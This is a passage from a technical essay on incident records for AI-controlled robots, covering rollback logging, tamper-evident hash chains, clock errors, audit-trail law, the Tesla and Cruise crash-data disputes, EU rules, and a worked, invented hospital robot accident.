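An investigator reading the trail knows that version 8 was live until 10:15:20, but not when it started. Since the trial could last no more than 30 seconds, the switch happened at 10:14:50 or later. The arm hit the nurse at 10:15:12, so version 8 was controlling it if the switch happened before then, and version 7 if it happened afterwards. The trail records the final state accurately but doesn't show which policy moved the arm.

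The record is worse if the collision disconnects the battery, because the guard never runs, no "rolled back" entry is written, and the last entry shows version 8 passing its earlier test. Version 7 is the last version with a "promoted" entry, so an investigator might wrongly blame it. Qin and colleagues mention in their discussion of limitations that a sudden crash might leave a "canary running" entry open, but their specification does not produce such an entry.

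The robot should instead write to permanent storage before the switch and again once it has checked what it loaded:

| Time | Entry |
|---|---|
| 10:15:00.0 | Starting switch from 7 to 8, on trial until 10:15:30 at the latest, under a named release rule |
| 10:15:00.4 | Version 8 loaded, with its configuration hash |
| 10:15:20.1 | Error ended the trial, restoring version 7 |
| 10:15:20.5 | Version 7 loaded, with its configuration hash |

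These entries show that the accident at 10:15:12 happened during version 8's trial. If the power fails at 10:15:00.2, the investigator should enter "unknown" for the version only for the moments after the first entry. Keeping the robot still during each switch would make that uncertainty harmless.

An entry written before the switch is compatible with the audit-first rule, because it records that a trial is starting, not that it succeeded. Qin and colleagues propose something similar as future work, an on-disk journal of the live version that software could use to recover after stopping suddenly. Investigators need such a journal even when the software recovers perfectly. The researchers write that after a "rolled back" entry, the system behaves "as if the deploy never happened". That is a good aim for the robot's next movement, but investigators still need a record that version 8 was live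 when the nurse was injured.

Investigators can check the trail against the model identifier that a robot saves with each chunk of actions. If the identifier shows version 7 at 10:15:12 and the trail shows version 8, one of the two records is wrong.

### Old entries in a ring buffer

Qin and colleagues describe their audit trail as append-only but store it in a ring buffer, which normally has a fixed size and overwrites its oldest entries when full. This is hard to reconcile with an append-only record, where new entries never replace old ones. They also describe writing the entries to a database, which might keep what the buffer overwrites, but they give neither the size of the buffer nor a retention period for the database.

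The buffer is also the episodic memory that the robot's planner consults, so records of version changes may share its limited space with records of ordinary events. If the buffer held 10,000 entries and the robot added one every ten seconds, it would add 2,880 in an eight-hour day and fill the buffer in about three and a half days. If a version was installed on Monday, its installation entry could be gone by Friday, even though the robot was still running that version. The longer a version runs without trouble, the more likely it is that nobody can look up when it was installed or who ordered it.

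Developers can avoid this by storing version and rollback entries, which take up little space, separately from everyday events. If the robot has to use a ring buffer, it should save a new copy of the entry for its current version before overwriting the old one. It should also copy each entry to a computer elsewhere, because a collision could destroy the robot's own storage.

### A rollback across a fleet

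Some robots in a fleet may complete a rollback while others are switched off or out of contact. Qin and colleagues propose a way to coordinate a trial across several "bridges", the programs that manage deployments to the robots. Each bridge runs its own canary and votes on whether to continue. A coordinator then tells every bridge to promote the new version if all of them vote to continue, or to roll back if any bridge votes against continuing or fails to answer in time.

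The researchers have not built or tested this protocol, and it appears to conflict with their own deadline rule. A bridge that has passed its canary keeps the new version live while it waits for the coordinator's decision. If the coordinator is down for an hour, robots could run the new version for an hour instead of the intended 30 seconds. The trail would show only that the version had passed, with no final outcome. A robot should return to the old version at the deadline or record an extension and the name of whoever allowed it.

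A robot that was switched off may also miss the rollback order. Suppose a developer orders a rollback on 200 robots, and it succeeds on 190, fails on six and doesn't reach four that are in a storeroom with flat batteries. A summary of "95% complete" is accurate, but one of the four could go back to work a month later with the withdrawn version. EASA's rule for the Airbus jets handled this better than a calendar deadline would have, because it required the fix before each aircraft's next flight, except for up to three flights without passengers to reach a repair base. A robot could follow the same rule by checking for outstanding rollbacks when it starts, and staying out of service until it has installed the required version and recorded the new hash.

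## Whether the record can be trusted and who may read it

An entry in an incident record, whether a hash recorded after a rollback, an approval, a command or a joint angle, helps an investigator only if it hasn't changed since it was recorded. The company that stores the record may have the most to lose from what it shows. An investigator has to check four separate properties, because having three doesn't guarantee the fourth.

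| Property | What the investigator asks | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | Has anybody changed an entry since the robot wrote it? | A technician edits a speed after an accident |
| Complete | Is anything missing? | The recorder skips two seconds because its storage is busy |
| True when written | Did the entry match what happened? | A faulty sensor reports an empty corridor |
| Correctly timed | Is the time on the entry right? | A tablet's clock is running fast |

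### A hash chain worked by hand

AuthGuard-R's log is a hash chain, in which each entry's hash depends on the entry and the hash before it. Suppose a robot logs its speed in centimetres a second and uses a toy hash rule that multiplies the previous hash by 7, adds the new speed and keeps the last two digits. The first entry has no previous hash, so the rule starts from 0.

| Entry | Speed | Calculation | Hash |
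|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 7 × 0 + 30 = 30 | 30 |
| 2 | 80 | 7 × 30 + 80 = 290 | 90 |
| 3 | 5 | 7 × 90 + 5 = 635 | 35 |

The robot hits a visitor while travelling at 80, and somebody later changes the recorded speed to 30. An investigator who recalculates the second hash gets 7 × 30 + 30 = 240 and keeps the last two digits, 40, which don't match the stored 90. If the forger replaces the 90 with 40, the third hash no longer matches, because 7 × 40 + 5 = 285 gives 85 and the stored hash is 35. But a forger who can rewrite the whole file can store the hashes 30, 40 and 85, and every hash will then match its recalculated value.

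An outside copy of the latest hash exposes this forgery. If the robot sent 35 to the hospital's insurer after the third entry, a chain ending in 85 cannot be the original. The copy would also expose deletion of the last entry, since the shortened chain would end in 90. The toy rule, unlike SHA-256, is too weak for real use, because a forger could change the third speed to 55 and make the chain end in 35 again.

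The outside copy of the hash protects only the entries written before the robot sent it. If a robot sends its latest hash every hour on the hour and hits someone at 10:50, a forger has ten minutes to rewrite everything recorded since 10:00. The robot should therefore send its latest hash every few seconds, and again immediately after any contact.

*Right to History* (Zhang, 2026) describes PunkGo, logging software for AI agents that uses a Merkle tree. It hashes each entry, then repeatedly combines the hashes in pairs until one root hash remains. To prove that an entry belongs to a log of 10,000, PunkGo supplies one 32-byte hash from each of 14 levels. These total 448 bytes, the size Zhang reports. A lawyer could use such a proof to check one command without reading the other 9,999 entries. But Zhang acknowledges that anyone with full administrator control of the computer could stop PunkGo,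 edit the stored entries and rebuild the tree. Preventing or detecting this would require protected hardware and copies of the root kept elsewhere.

Neither the chain nor the outside copy shows that the entries are true or that the log is complete. If a faulty sensor had reported 30 while the robot was moving at 80, the chain would have preserved the 30. If the robot had never written the second entry, the other two would still form a valid chain, and the insurer's copy would match it.

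Some recorders allow gaps by design. The recorder in *NovaFabric* (Seyedkazemi Ardebili, 2026) lets an AI agent carry on by default when recording fails, so a record with a valid signature can still lack entries. That is sensible for office software, but a robot near people should probably finish what it is doing, move somewhere safe and refuse new tasks until its recorder works. Numbering the entries and adding the heartbeat that Winfield and colleagues recommended after their exoskeleton exercise would at least reveal many gaps. To check whether an entry is true, an investigator needs independent evidence, such as a second sensor or a bystander's video.

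### A clock error that reverses the order

Suppose an operator's tablet runs 0.4 seconds fast.

| Event | True time | Time in the record |
|---|---|---|
| Operator sends "kick" | 14:02:10.1 | 14:02:10.5, from the tablet |
| Robot's leg starts to move | 14:02:10.3 | 14:02:10.3, from the robot |

According to the record, the robot's leg moved 0.2 seconds before the command, so the robot appears to have kicked without being commanded to. Nobody has altered the record, and both events are in it. An investigator who knows that the tablet's clock was 0.4 seconds ahead can subtract that from the command's timestamp and recover the true sequence.

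Usually an investigator knows only the largest likely error of each clock. The recorded times then establish the order of a command and a motion only if

|t_motion − t_command| > e_tablet + e_robot

where the two e terms are those largest errors. If each clock is accurate to within 0.15 seconds, events that appear 0.2 seconds apart could have happened in either order. Errors also grow. A clock that gains 20 millionths of a second every second is 1.7 seconds fast after a day, so the record should include each synchronisation and the correction it made.

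Hashes can establish some of the order of events without clocks. *Audita* (Du and Chen, 2026) proposes that every message between robots and their controllers include the hashes of the messages it acts on. If the instruction to the leg contains the hash of the operator's command, the command must have come first. This doesn't help with events that send no message, such as a child stepping forward. A timestamp from an outside service shows only that an entry existed by a certain time, and the event itself could have happened much earlier.

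### The audit-trail rule in Part 11

Part 11, the US rules on electronic records and signatures, also covers what happens when somebody changes a record. The clause on audit trails, in eCFR's *Controls for closed systems*, contains four duties:

- A computer, rather than the person making the change, must create the trail and add the date and time.
- The trail must cover entries and actions by operators that create, modify or delete a record.
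- A change must not obscure what the record contained before.
- The company must keep the trail for at least as long as the record itself, and let the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) inspect and copy it.

If a technician lowered a robot's recorded grip limit from 100 newtons to 80 the day after the robot injured a nurse, this rule would let an investigator see both values and the time of the change. The rule would also forbid a ring buffer that overwrote the history of a record still in use.

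Part 11 applies to records that other FDA rules require, so it wouldn't normally cover a robot that delivers linen. It also has gaps as a model for robot records, because it focuses on what operators do and doesn't require records to give the reason for a change.

FDA has also been reluctant to enforce the clause. Companies had complained that broad readings of Part 11 would raise costs and discourage new technology. In *Part 11, Electronic Records; Electronic Signatures* (2003), FDA said it did not intend to enforce the audit-trail requirement while it re-examined the rules. Part 11 stayed in force, as did any requirements in other FDA rules to record dates and preserve earlier entries. FDA still recommended that companies consider audit trails, especially where people routinely create, change or delete regulated records. The cost argument is weaker for a robot's version and approval entries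 because they take up very little space, although companies would also have to pay to build and test the software.

### Which evidence disappears first

After an accident, an investigator should collect the shortest-lived evidence first. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) ranks nine kinds of evidence about AI systems from shortest-lived to longest-lived. Most of the nine have a robot equivalent, although the ranking is not specific to robots.

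| Place in the ranking | Evidence | Robot equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Working memory of the AI chip | Half-finished calculations for the next movement |
| 2 | The exact input to the model | Camera images, joint readings and prompt |
| 3–4 | Messages in transit, and the computer's main memory | Commands on the network, unfinished chunks of actions |
| 5 | Logs | Action trace, error messages |
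| 6–7 | Stored documents, records of actions, and the system's memory | Maps, skill library, past tasks |
| 8–9 | Weights, training data and training history | The same |

Investigators can rarely recover the first few kinds of evidence unless the robot was already saving them. The final two survive longest and often explain the most, but the developer usually holds them. Dehghantanha and Homayoun point out that the people first affected by an accident therefore have the least access to the evidence that could explain it.

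They illustrate this with an invented case in which an AI assistant steers a financial firm's clients towards a fraudulent product. The model's provider can examine its weights and training data, and reaches a conclusion with high confidence. The firm has only logs, prompts and stored documents, and reaches medium confidence. An outside regulator has low confidence, because it sees only what the assistant did and the provider has since updated the model. For a robot, the regulator could use a provider's signed configuration hash to check whether the model had changed, but would still need access to the old version.

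This workflow is useful for planning an investigation, although the paper describes it as a first scaffold, not yet evaluated on a collection of real cases. It also gives the highest confidence to the provider, which may have the strongest reason to find somebody else at fault. An investigator should be able to repeat the provider's tests, or at least watch a neutral expert do so.

### Signed messages and degrees of responsibility

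When several machines contribute to an accident, each company may have a log suggesting that another company was at fault. Du and Chen's system, Audita, is meant to settle such disputes with records that no company can rewrite undetected. Each message includes its author, its content, the hashes of the messages it acts on, the effect its author intends and a digital signature. A recorder seals the messages in batches, and the robot's maker, the site's operator, the insurer and the regulator can all hold the same root hash.

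Audita then works out who contributed to the accident. It discards commands whose effects never reached the accident, and tests the rest by replaying events without them. Each cause gets a degree of responsibility:

ρ = 1 ÷ (|X| + |W|)

X is a smallest set of messages whose removal would have prevented the accident. W is the set of other messages that the replay must hold fixed for the test to work. Suppose two controllers each tell a hospital robot to enter a room, and either command is enough. The accident would have been prevented only if both commands were removed, so X contains two messages, W is empty, and each controller's degree is ½. If the robot had needed both commands, removing either would have prevented the accident and each degree would be 1, so the degrees are not shares of the compensation.

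Audita finds a party culpable only if it helped cause the accident and broke a duty registered beforehand. Audita can therefore report that a controller broke a duty without affecting the outcome, or that it helped cause an accident while meeting all its registered duties.

These results depend on three assumptions, all of them difficult for robots:

- **Exact replay.** The software must give the same output every time. Du and Chen ran replays one at a time on an otherwise idle server to avoid rounding differences.
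- **No influence outside the record.** Robots also affect one another physically. If one pushes a trolley into another's path, no message records the effect.
- **Secure keys.** Nobody may steal a signing key, and a shared login would cause the same problem.

Du and Chen first tested Audita on groups of language models solving school maths problems. They measured the gap between the reported and true degrees of responsibility, so a score of 0 is perfect. Audita scored 0.159, compared with 0.589 for a language model that read the log and named a culprit. In 300 simulated accidents with no culprit, Audita blamed nobody. The language models named somebody every time, even though the prompt allowed them to answer "none".

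The tampering tests are the most relevant to incident records. When the researchers forged entries in an unsigned log, Audita blamed an innocent party in all 450 attempts. The same forgeries had no effect when the log was signed and sealed. Deleting entries from the sealed log made the results less precise, but Audita flagged what was missing and reported a range that always included the true value. When the researchers moved 31% of the coordination outside the record, Audita missed some responsibility but did not assign anyone too much blame.

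An insider with a valid key can do more damage. In 600 simulated incidents, attackers who followed the signing rules made an innocent party a genuine cause of the harm. Audita still found that party not culpable, because it had broken no duty. This protection depends on which duties are listed. Applying a different standard to the same facts changed the finding of culpability in 69.8% of cases. If a park never registered a duty to keep its robot away from children, its record could be fully sealed and still show no one at fault.

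Audita made no errors on Du and Chen's own set of simulated robot accidents, which drew on 42 public accident records. This is limited evidence of accuracy, because they calculated the right answers by replay, using the same idea of causation as the system. On a separate set of logs that nobody could replay, Audita identified the right culprit 40.8% of the time, no better than language models, which scored between 41% and 51%. Du and Chen have not tested it on physical robots. For now, the evidence supports signing and sealing messages much more strongly than automatic findings of blame.

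### Missing, withheld and unreported facts

An outsider who asks for data and receives none may be facing any of several problems, and they need different remedies.

| Situation | What the holder has | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Missing data | Nothing, because the recorder failed or something erased the data | Better recording and a freeze after accidents |
| Data held but not found | The data, without knowing it | An outside list of files and receipts |
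| Withheld data | The data, and chooses not to hand them over | Power to compel disclosure, with penalties |
| Incomplete report | The facts, but leaves some out of its account | Raw data sent straight to the regulator |

The first three can look identical from outside. To tell them apart, an investigator needs either evidence that the holder doesn't control or a log of what the holder did with the data.

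### The crash data in Benavides v. Tesla

On 25 April 2019, a Tesla Model S hit a parked car in Key Largo, Florida. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and seriously injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. The driver said he was using Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, when he looked away to pick up a dropped phone.

The car packaged its crash data into a file called a snapshot and uploaded it to Tesla. Thadani and Siddiqui report in *Tesla said it didn’t have key data in a fatal crash* that Tesla's servers confirmed receipt. The car then marked its own copy for deletion, which was standard practice.

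Lawyers for Angulo and the Benavides family began asking Tesla for the crash data in May 2023. The US District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Sealed Order on Motion for Rule 37 Sanctions* (2025) describes the dispute. Tesla searched its servers using its usual two identifiers, did not find the data snapshot, and concluded that the car had never sent it. In August 2024 the plaintiffs obtained the car's computers from the Florida Highway Patrol. Their experts recovered the whole snapshot and found that the car had sent it to Tesla after the crash. Tesla then admitted that it had held the data all along.

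The plaintiffs accused Tesla of deliberately hiding the data and trying to destroy them. They asked the court to enter judgment against the company, or at least to treat Autopilot as defective. Tesla replied that it had made a reasonable mistake or, at worst, a negligent oversight. Judge Beth Bloom found too little evidence that Tesla had acted deliberately. She called its failure negligent and ordered it to pay the plaintiffs' costs of obtaining and testing the data. On the court's findings, Tesla held the data but had failed to find them.

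Thadani and Siddiqui report testimony from an Autopilot engineer that someone at Tesla had probably taken "affirmative action to delete" the copy in the company's central database. The judge was not persuaded that Tesla had deliberately tried to destroy evidence, and people can delete files for innocent reasons. A trail like the one in Part 11, with a name and a reason added, could have shown who deleted what and why.

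The evidence on the car's computers was also nearly lost. About two months after the crash, a police investigator took them to a Tesla service centre. The technician later testified that he had not switched on the Autopilot computer, but Tesla withdrew that testimony after finding evidence that contradicted it. According to the plaintiffs' forensic engineer, switching on the computer could start automatic updates and put the snapshot at risk. For the same reason, an investigator should copy a damaged robot's storage before anyone restarts it, although anything held only in working memory will already be gone.

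The two sides still disagreed about the cause after the data was recovered. A video made from the snapshot showed the car detecting a vehicle about 170 feet away and a pedestrian about 116 feet away. Tesla argued that the driver had enough time to react, while the plaintiffs argued that the car should have warned him that the road was ending. The jury found Tesla 33% liable and ordered it to pay $243 million.

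Tesla's lawyer called the company's handling of the data "clumsy" but denied any impropriety. After the trial, Tesla complained that the plaintiffs had misled the jury with prejudicial and irrelevant evidence about the lost data (Fortune, 2025). The judge upheld the verdict (Stempel, 2026, *Judge upholds $243M verdict against Tesla over fatal Autopilot crash*). In November 2026, Tesla was asking an appeals court to overturn it, still blaming the driver's recklessness (Curley, 2026, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*).

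### Cruise's account of its October 2023 crash

On 2 October 2023, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a company owned mainly by General Motors. The driverless car hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet underneath it.

Cruise had recorded all of this, and its staff knew about the dragging before they met regulators the next day. But its early reports to NHTSA described the collision without mentioning the dragging. California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits later that month, partly because it believed the company had misrepresented safety information. The department said Cruise had first shown it a video that ended before the car tried to pull over.

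Cruise replied at the time that it had shown the department the full video. A law firm Cruise hired to investigate reported in January 2024 that staff had meant to play the video without explaining it, but internet problems had interrupted it in some meetings. The firm blamed poor leadership and poor judgment, and did not conclude that staff had set out to mislead regulators. Cruise accepted the firm's findings.

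In September 2024 Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA a $1.5 million penalty for its incomplete reports. Two months later, in an agreement with federal prosecutors, it admitted submitting a false report to influence a federal investigation and agreed to a $500,000 fine. Even a perfect recorder would not have prevented this, because the data contained what Cruise's account omitted. A regulator that automatically received the footage from the car would not have had to rely on the company's description or internet connection.

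### What EU law requires

Duties in the EU's AI Act would help with all of these problems. High-risk systems must log events automatically, and both the provider and the organisation using the system must keep the logs they control for at least six months. A provider must report a serious incident within 15 days of learning of it, or within ten if somebody has died. Until it has told the authorities, the provider must not alter the system in a way that could affect a later search for the cause. Six months is short for a lawsuit. The Benavides family sued almost two years after the crash, so an accident should suspend deletion of the logs.

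The Act's duties on logs and incident reports will not apply directly to most robots, because amendments in force since 27 July 2026 leave AI requirements for machinery to the Machinery Regulation. The amendments also postponed the high-risk rules, which Zhang gives as enforceable from 2 August 2026. The rules now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses that the Act itself lists as high-risk, such as evaluating workers, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in certain regulated products.

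A hospital's delivery robot would therefore fall mainly under the Machinery Regulation, which requires narrower logs, unless it also had a use on the Act's own list. When the European Commission adds its AI requirements to that Regulation, it should include the six-month minimum, the reporting deadlines and the ban on altering evidence, because robots can injure people in ways that most software cannot.

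The EU's 2024 Product Liability Directive gives injured people a more direct way to get the data. It covers products, including software, that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. If an injured person presents enough evidence to make a claim plausible, a court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence it has. If the defendant doesn't comply, the court must presume that the product was defective unless the defendant proves otherwise. The injured person doesn't have to show that the defendant acted in bad faith. That requirement was the obstacle to the heavier penalties in the Tesla case.

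However, a court cannot order a company to disclose data that it never recorded. The Directive partly addresses this by letting courts presume a defect when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that a defect is likely. Another limit is that the Directive applies mainly to manufacturers and others in the supply chain. It would usually not cover an amusement park that only operates a robot, so an injured visitor might need national law to obtain the park's approvals.

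### Workers, bystanders and trade secrets

A recorder that captures enough to explain an accident also records people who were not involved in one. A robot's camera may film patients in bed, and its log of confirmations could show how quickly each nurse answers. An employer could use those times to rank the nurses. They would then have a good reason to avoid the robot or press "yes" without looking, which would make the record less accurate.

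Saving images only around an event and leaving out people's names would reduce the problem, although investigators would lose footage of some near misses. The hospital could also ban using incident data to judge workers' performance and log each time someone opens the file. Workers would still have to trust their employer to honor the ban, so an outside body should hold the key to the images.

Developers may reasonably object that investigators could expose their weights or training data, but an investigator seldom needs to take a copy away. A neutral expert could check the weights against the recorded hash, replay the accident on the developer's computers and report only the results.

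Securing recorded data can also make independent checks impossible. The hacker who recovered the snapshot for the plaintiffs told Thadani and Siddiqui that Tesla had since tightened access to crash data, and that he could not extract it from a similar accident today. Tighter security may protect drivers' privacy and keep out thieves, but it also leaves the manufacturer as the only source of the data. A robot maker that encrypts its recorder's data should have to give an independent body a second key.

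### No-blame inquiries and liability

Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the international standard for investigating aircraft accidents, makes prevention the only purpose of an investigation. Investigators do not apportion blame or liability, which courts decide separately. The Annex also restricts the release of witness statements and cockpit voice recordings for other purposes, so that people can speak openly. US federal law bars using the National Transportation Safety Board's accident reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages, though courts can still hear much of the underlying factual evidence.

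Naming the person who approved a robot could undermine this approach. A ward manager who expects to see her name in a lawsuit might refuse to sign, or approve conditions so vague that nobody could show she was wrong. Staff might also stop reporting near misses.

But leaving out approvers' names can harm operators. After the Uber crash in Tempe, the Board listed the company's poor oversight among the contributing factors, yet prosecutors charged only the safety operator, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. The person closest to the machine is usually easy to identify, but the people who set the working conditions are harder to identify without approval records, so the operator alone may be blamed.

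A better division is between records people make before an accident and statements they give afterwards. An approval is evidence of a decision, like a mechanic's signature, and a court should be able to see it. When a manager agrees to help a safety inquiry and explains in an interview what she misunderstood, the interview should have the protection that Annex 13 gives to witness statements, because it exists only through her cooperation.

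### Separate access levels

These competing demands suggest giving different readers different parts of the record.

| Reader | Access without a court order | Further access and its conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Safety investigator | The full record, including names and interviews | None needed |
| Regulator | Trace, images, versions and approvals | Interviews, only if the law permits |
| Injured person | A list of all files with hashes and times, the trace around the accident, and approvers' roles | Approvers' names and a replay by a neutral expert, by court order |
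| Developer | Technical data, with faces and staff names removed | Identifying details, if needed for its defence |
| Employer | Faults, versions and approvals | Individual staff's response times, only for an accident inquiry |
| Public | Date, place, robot, release name and whether it was within its approved conditions | The rest, only if the investigator publishes it |

Under this arrangement, the plaintiffs in the Tesla case would have had an outside list showing that the car had created and sent a snapshot, so Tesla could not have treated an unsuccessful search as proof that the snapshot had never arrived. In the Cruise case, the regulator would have had the whole video. A developer could also defend its policy without learning which nurse was on duty.

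It would work less well on a small ward. If only one equipment manager can approve robots, giving her role identifies her. A court order could also override any technical limit, so interviews need legal protection as well as a separate key.

The levels would mean little if the company under investigation controlled all the keys and the only copy. An independent custodian could hold a second, encrypted copy and divide the key between two organisations, so that neither could open it alone. The custodian could also be careless or dishonest, so it would have to log its disclosures and send the latest hash of that log to another party.

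## A worked incident record

This case is invented. On 9 March 2027, a hospital robot called H-17, a wheeled base with one arm, was moving linen in Ward B when its arm broke a porter's wrist by trapping it against a shelf. H-17 was one of four robots running version 8 of their policy in an eight-hour canary trial. The developer had approved version 8 for Ward A only, but a ward coordinator had moved H-17 because Ward B's own robot was broken. A remote worker confirmed the task just before the arm moved. Twenty-five minutes after the accident, the developer ordered all four robots back to version 7, but the rollback failed on one, H-09.

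### The record

In the last column, "per release" means each time a robot's version changes, including rollbacks. "Per control handover" includes each time the robot requests a decision from a person.

| Part | Field | Example value | Who or what writes it | When |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy configuration | Running configuration hash | Version 8, 9d3a…, loaded at 08:00:41 | Robot, after reading its loaded files | Per release, and continuously with each chunk of actions |
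| Policy configuration | Configuration list and archived files | Weights, prompt, calibration, 60 actions between looks | Developer's build software | Per release |
| Rollback state | Start of the switch | 08:00:00, from 7 to 8, on trial until 16:00 | Robot | Per release |
| Rollback state | Rollback order | 14:31:00, from 8 to 7, because of an injury, ordered by the release manager | Deployment software | Per release |
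| Rollback state | Result on each robot | H-03 and H-12 complete, H-17 held as evidence, H-09 failed | Each robot | Per release |
| Standing approvals | Release approval | Version 8 by its hash, four named robots, Ward A only, 9 March until 16:00 | D. Moreau, release manager | Per release |
| Standing approvals | Commissioning | H-17 in Wards A and B with version 7, in Ward A with version 8 | S. Iqbal, equipment manager | Per release |
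| Standing approvals | Task permission | Move linen in Ward B until 30 June 2027 | T. Berg, ward manager | Once, then as a reference per task |
| Context | Robot and tool | H-17, gripper G-204 | Robot, from electronic serial numbers | Per task |
| Context | Site and map | Linen bay, map B-12, move ordered by P. Lind, ward coordinator | Robot | Per task |
| Context | Task instruction | "Move the linen on shelf 2 to the trolley", from a named nurse at 14:05:30 | Ward tablet | Per task |
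| Context | People detected | None within 1 metre | Safety sensor | Continuously |
| Context | Active safety limit | 1 metre a second | Safety controller | Continuously |
| Run-time authority | Holder of control | Learned policy, 14:06:14.7 to 14:06:16.3, ended by a safety stop | Robot | Per control handover |
| Run-time authority | Request and worker's view | "Move the linen now?", with a still picture from 14:06:09.8 | Remote-assistance software | Per control handover |
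| Run-time authority | Answer | "Yes", from worker RA-22, who may confirm tasks; sent 14:06:14.5, arrived 14:06:14.7 | Worker's console and robot | Per control handover |
| Action trace | Camera images and joint readings | All frames around the accident, with those the policy used marked | Robot | Continuously |
| Action trace | Movement proposed | Sweep at 0.9 metres a second | Policy software | Continuously |
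| Action trace | Movement permitted | The same | Safety controller | Continuously |
| Action trace | Movement made | The same, until contact at 14:06:16.2 | Joint sensors | Continuously |
| Action trace | Random seed | 55172 | Policy software | Continuously |
| Integrity data | Entry numbers and heartbeat | Entry 48,211, robot running | Recorder | Continuously |
| Integrity data | Clock offsets | Corridor video camera 1.6 seconds slow | Hospital's time service | Continuously |
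| Integrity data | Outside copy of the latest hash | Sent every five seconds and just after contact | Recorder, to the hospital's insurer | Continuously |

Only the three approvals require somebody to fill in a form. A tool like *RoboLineage* could supply part of the configuration list from the metadata it stores with each set of weights, which its software protects from later changes.

### Reconstructing the accident

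| Time | Event | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 08:00:41 | H-17 finishes loading version 8 | Running configuration hash |
| 11:24:00 | It starts its first task in Ward B | Site and map |
| 14:05:30.0 | A nurse asks it to move linen | Task instruction |
| 14:06:10.0 | It asks the remote worker to confirm | Request and worker's view |
| 14:06:14.7 | The worker's "yes" arrives | Answer |
| 14:06:14.9 | The policy takes its last look before moving | Camera images |
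| 14:06:15.0 | The arm starts to move | Movement made |
| 14:06:15.1 | The porter walks into the linen bay | Corridor video, with its clock corrected |
| 14:06:15.3 | She comes into the robot's camera view | Camera images |
| 14:06:16.2 | The arm hits her wrist | Movement made |
| 14:06:16.3 | A force limit stops the arm | Holder of control |

The investigator can now answer the five questions.

1. **What happened?** The policy proposed a sweep at 0.9 metres a second, the safety controller permitted it, and the arm carried it out as commanded. The porter walked into its path after it had started. The robot's camera had her in view for 0.9 seconds before contact, but the policy used none of those images.

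2. **Which policy was running?** H-17 was running version 8, which had new weights and also carried out 60 actions before looking again, up from 15 in version 7. At 30 actions a second, that is two seconds instead of half a second. The investigator replays version 8 with the interval set back to 15. The replay matches the accident until 14:06:15.5, when the policy looks again, receives an image with the porter in it and orders the arm to stop. Allowing 0.1 seconds for the command and braking at 3 metres per second squared, the arm would have travelled another 23 centimetres. It would have stopped about 40 centimetres short of the point of contact, so the longer interval contributed to the accident.

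3. **In what context did it act?** A trolley in Ward B's linen bay hid the porter's legs from the safety sensor, which scans near the floor. The sensor reported nobody within a metre, so the safety controller kept the limit at 1 metre a second instead of lowering it to 0.25. Ward A keeps its trolleys elsewhere, so a trial there would probably not have revealed the blind spot.

4. **On whose authority?** The ward manager had allowed the task, and the remote worker had the power to confirm it. But nobody had approved version 8 for Ward B. The release approval covered only Ward A, and the equipment manager had checked H-17 in Ward B only with version 7. The coordinator ordered the move, and neither she nor the remote worker could extend those approvals.

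5. **In what update or rollback state?** H-17 was six hours into the canary, and nobody had yet ordered a rollback. The order at 14:31 succeeded on two robots and failed on H-09. Staff restarted H-09 the next morning, and at 07:50 its arm knocked over a drip stand. Its configuration hash showed that it was still running version 8.

The missing approval does not by itself explain the injury. If someone had approved H-17 for Ward B without testing it beside the trolley, the porter would have faced the same risk.

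The remote worker's picture was 4.7 seconds old when she pressed "yes", which could matter legally. Under the EU's Machinery Regulation, the supervisory function of an autonomous mobile machine may let a remote supervisor only stop the machine, start it, or move it to a safe position and state, and only when the supervisor can see its movement and working area, directly or indirectly. If "yes" started the arm, a regulator could ask whether an old still picture was enough. The hospital might reply that the worker was not the robot's supervisor and had only confirmed a task. The entries for her role and view would be important evidence on both points.

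### Removing one field at a time

We can find out which fields the investigator needs by removing one at a time and keeping all the others. Each row gives two explanations that the investigator can no longer tell apart without the removed field.

| Field removed | One explanation | Its rival |
|---|---|---|
| Running configuration hash | H-09 hit the drip stand while running version 7, so the old version is faulty too | H-09 was still running version 8 |
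| Configuration list and archived files | The new weights caused the accident | The longer interval between looks caused it |
| Start of the switch | Version 8 was on an eight-hour trial on H-17 | The developer had installed it permanently, against its own approval |
| Rollback order | The developer withdrew version 8 because of the injury | An automatic rule withdrew it for an unrelated fault |
| Rollback result on each robot | The order never reached H-09 | The order arrived, but the rollback failed |
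| Release approval | The hospital used version 8 outside its approved ward | The developer had approved it for Ward B without testing it there |
| Commissioning | Nobody had checked H-17 in Ward B | Somebody had, but with version 7 |
| Task permission | The ward manager had allowed this work | The nurse requested something the manager had not allowed |
| Site and map | H-17 was using Ward B's map | It was still using Ward A's map and speed zones |
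| Task instruction | A nurse requested the task | The robot's planner chose it |
| People detected | The sensor missed the porter | It detected her, but the safety controller ignored it |
| Active safety limit | The limit was 1 metre a second | The limit was 0.25, and the controller failed to enforce it |
| Holder of control | The policy was moving the arm | The remote worker was steering it |
| Request and worker's view | The worker overlooked the porter | The picture was taken before the porter arrived |
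| Answer | The robot waited for a "yes" | It moved without one |
| Camera images and joint readings | The policy received an image of the porter and kept going | It had no image of her |
| Movement proposed | The policy chose the fast sweep | The safety controller altered a slower one |
| Movement permitted | The safety controller let the fast sweep through | It ordered a slower one, and the motor went too fast |
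| Movement made | The arm hit the porter | She fell against an arm that had already stopped |
| Entry numbers and heartbeat | The worker never pressed "stop" | She did, but the recorder lost the entry |
| Clock offsets | The porter was in the bay before the worker pressed "yes" | She walked in afterwards |
| Outside copy of the latest hash | The worker saw the picture in the record | Somebody replaced the picture after the accident |

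Leaving the clock offset out of the record could shift blame to the wrong person. The porter entered the bay at 14:06:13.5 by the corridor camera's clock, a second before the worker pressed "yes". But that clock was slow, and after correction the porter's entry comes 0.6 seconds after the worker's answer. An investigator might still be able to measure the offset after the accident, but only if nobody has reset the clock.

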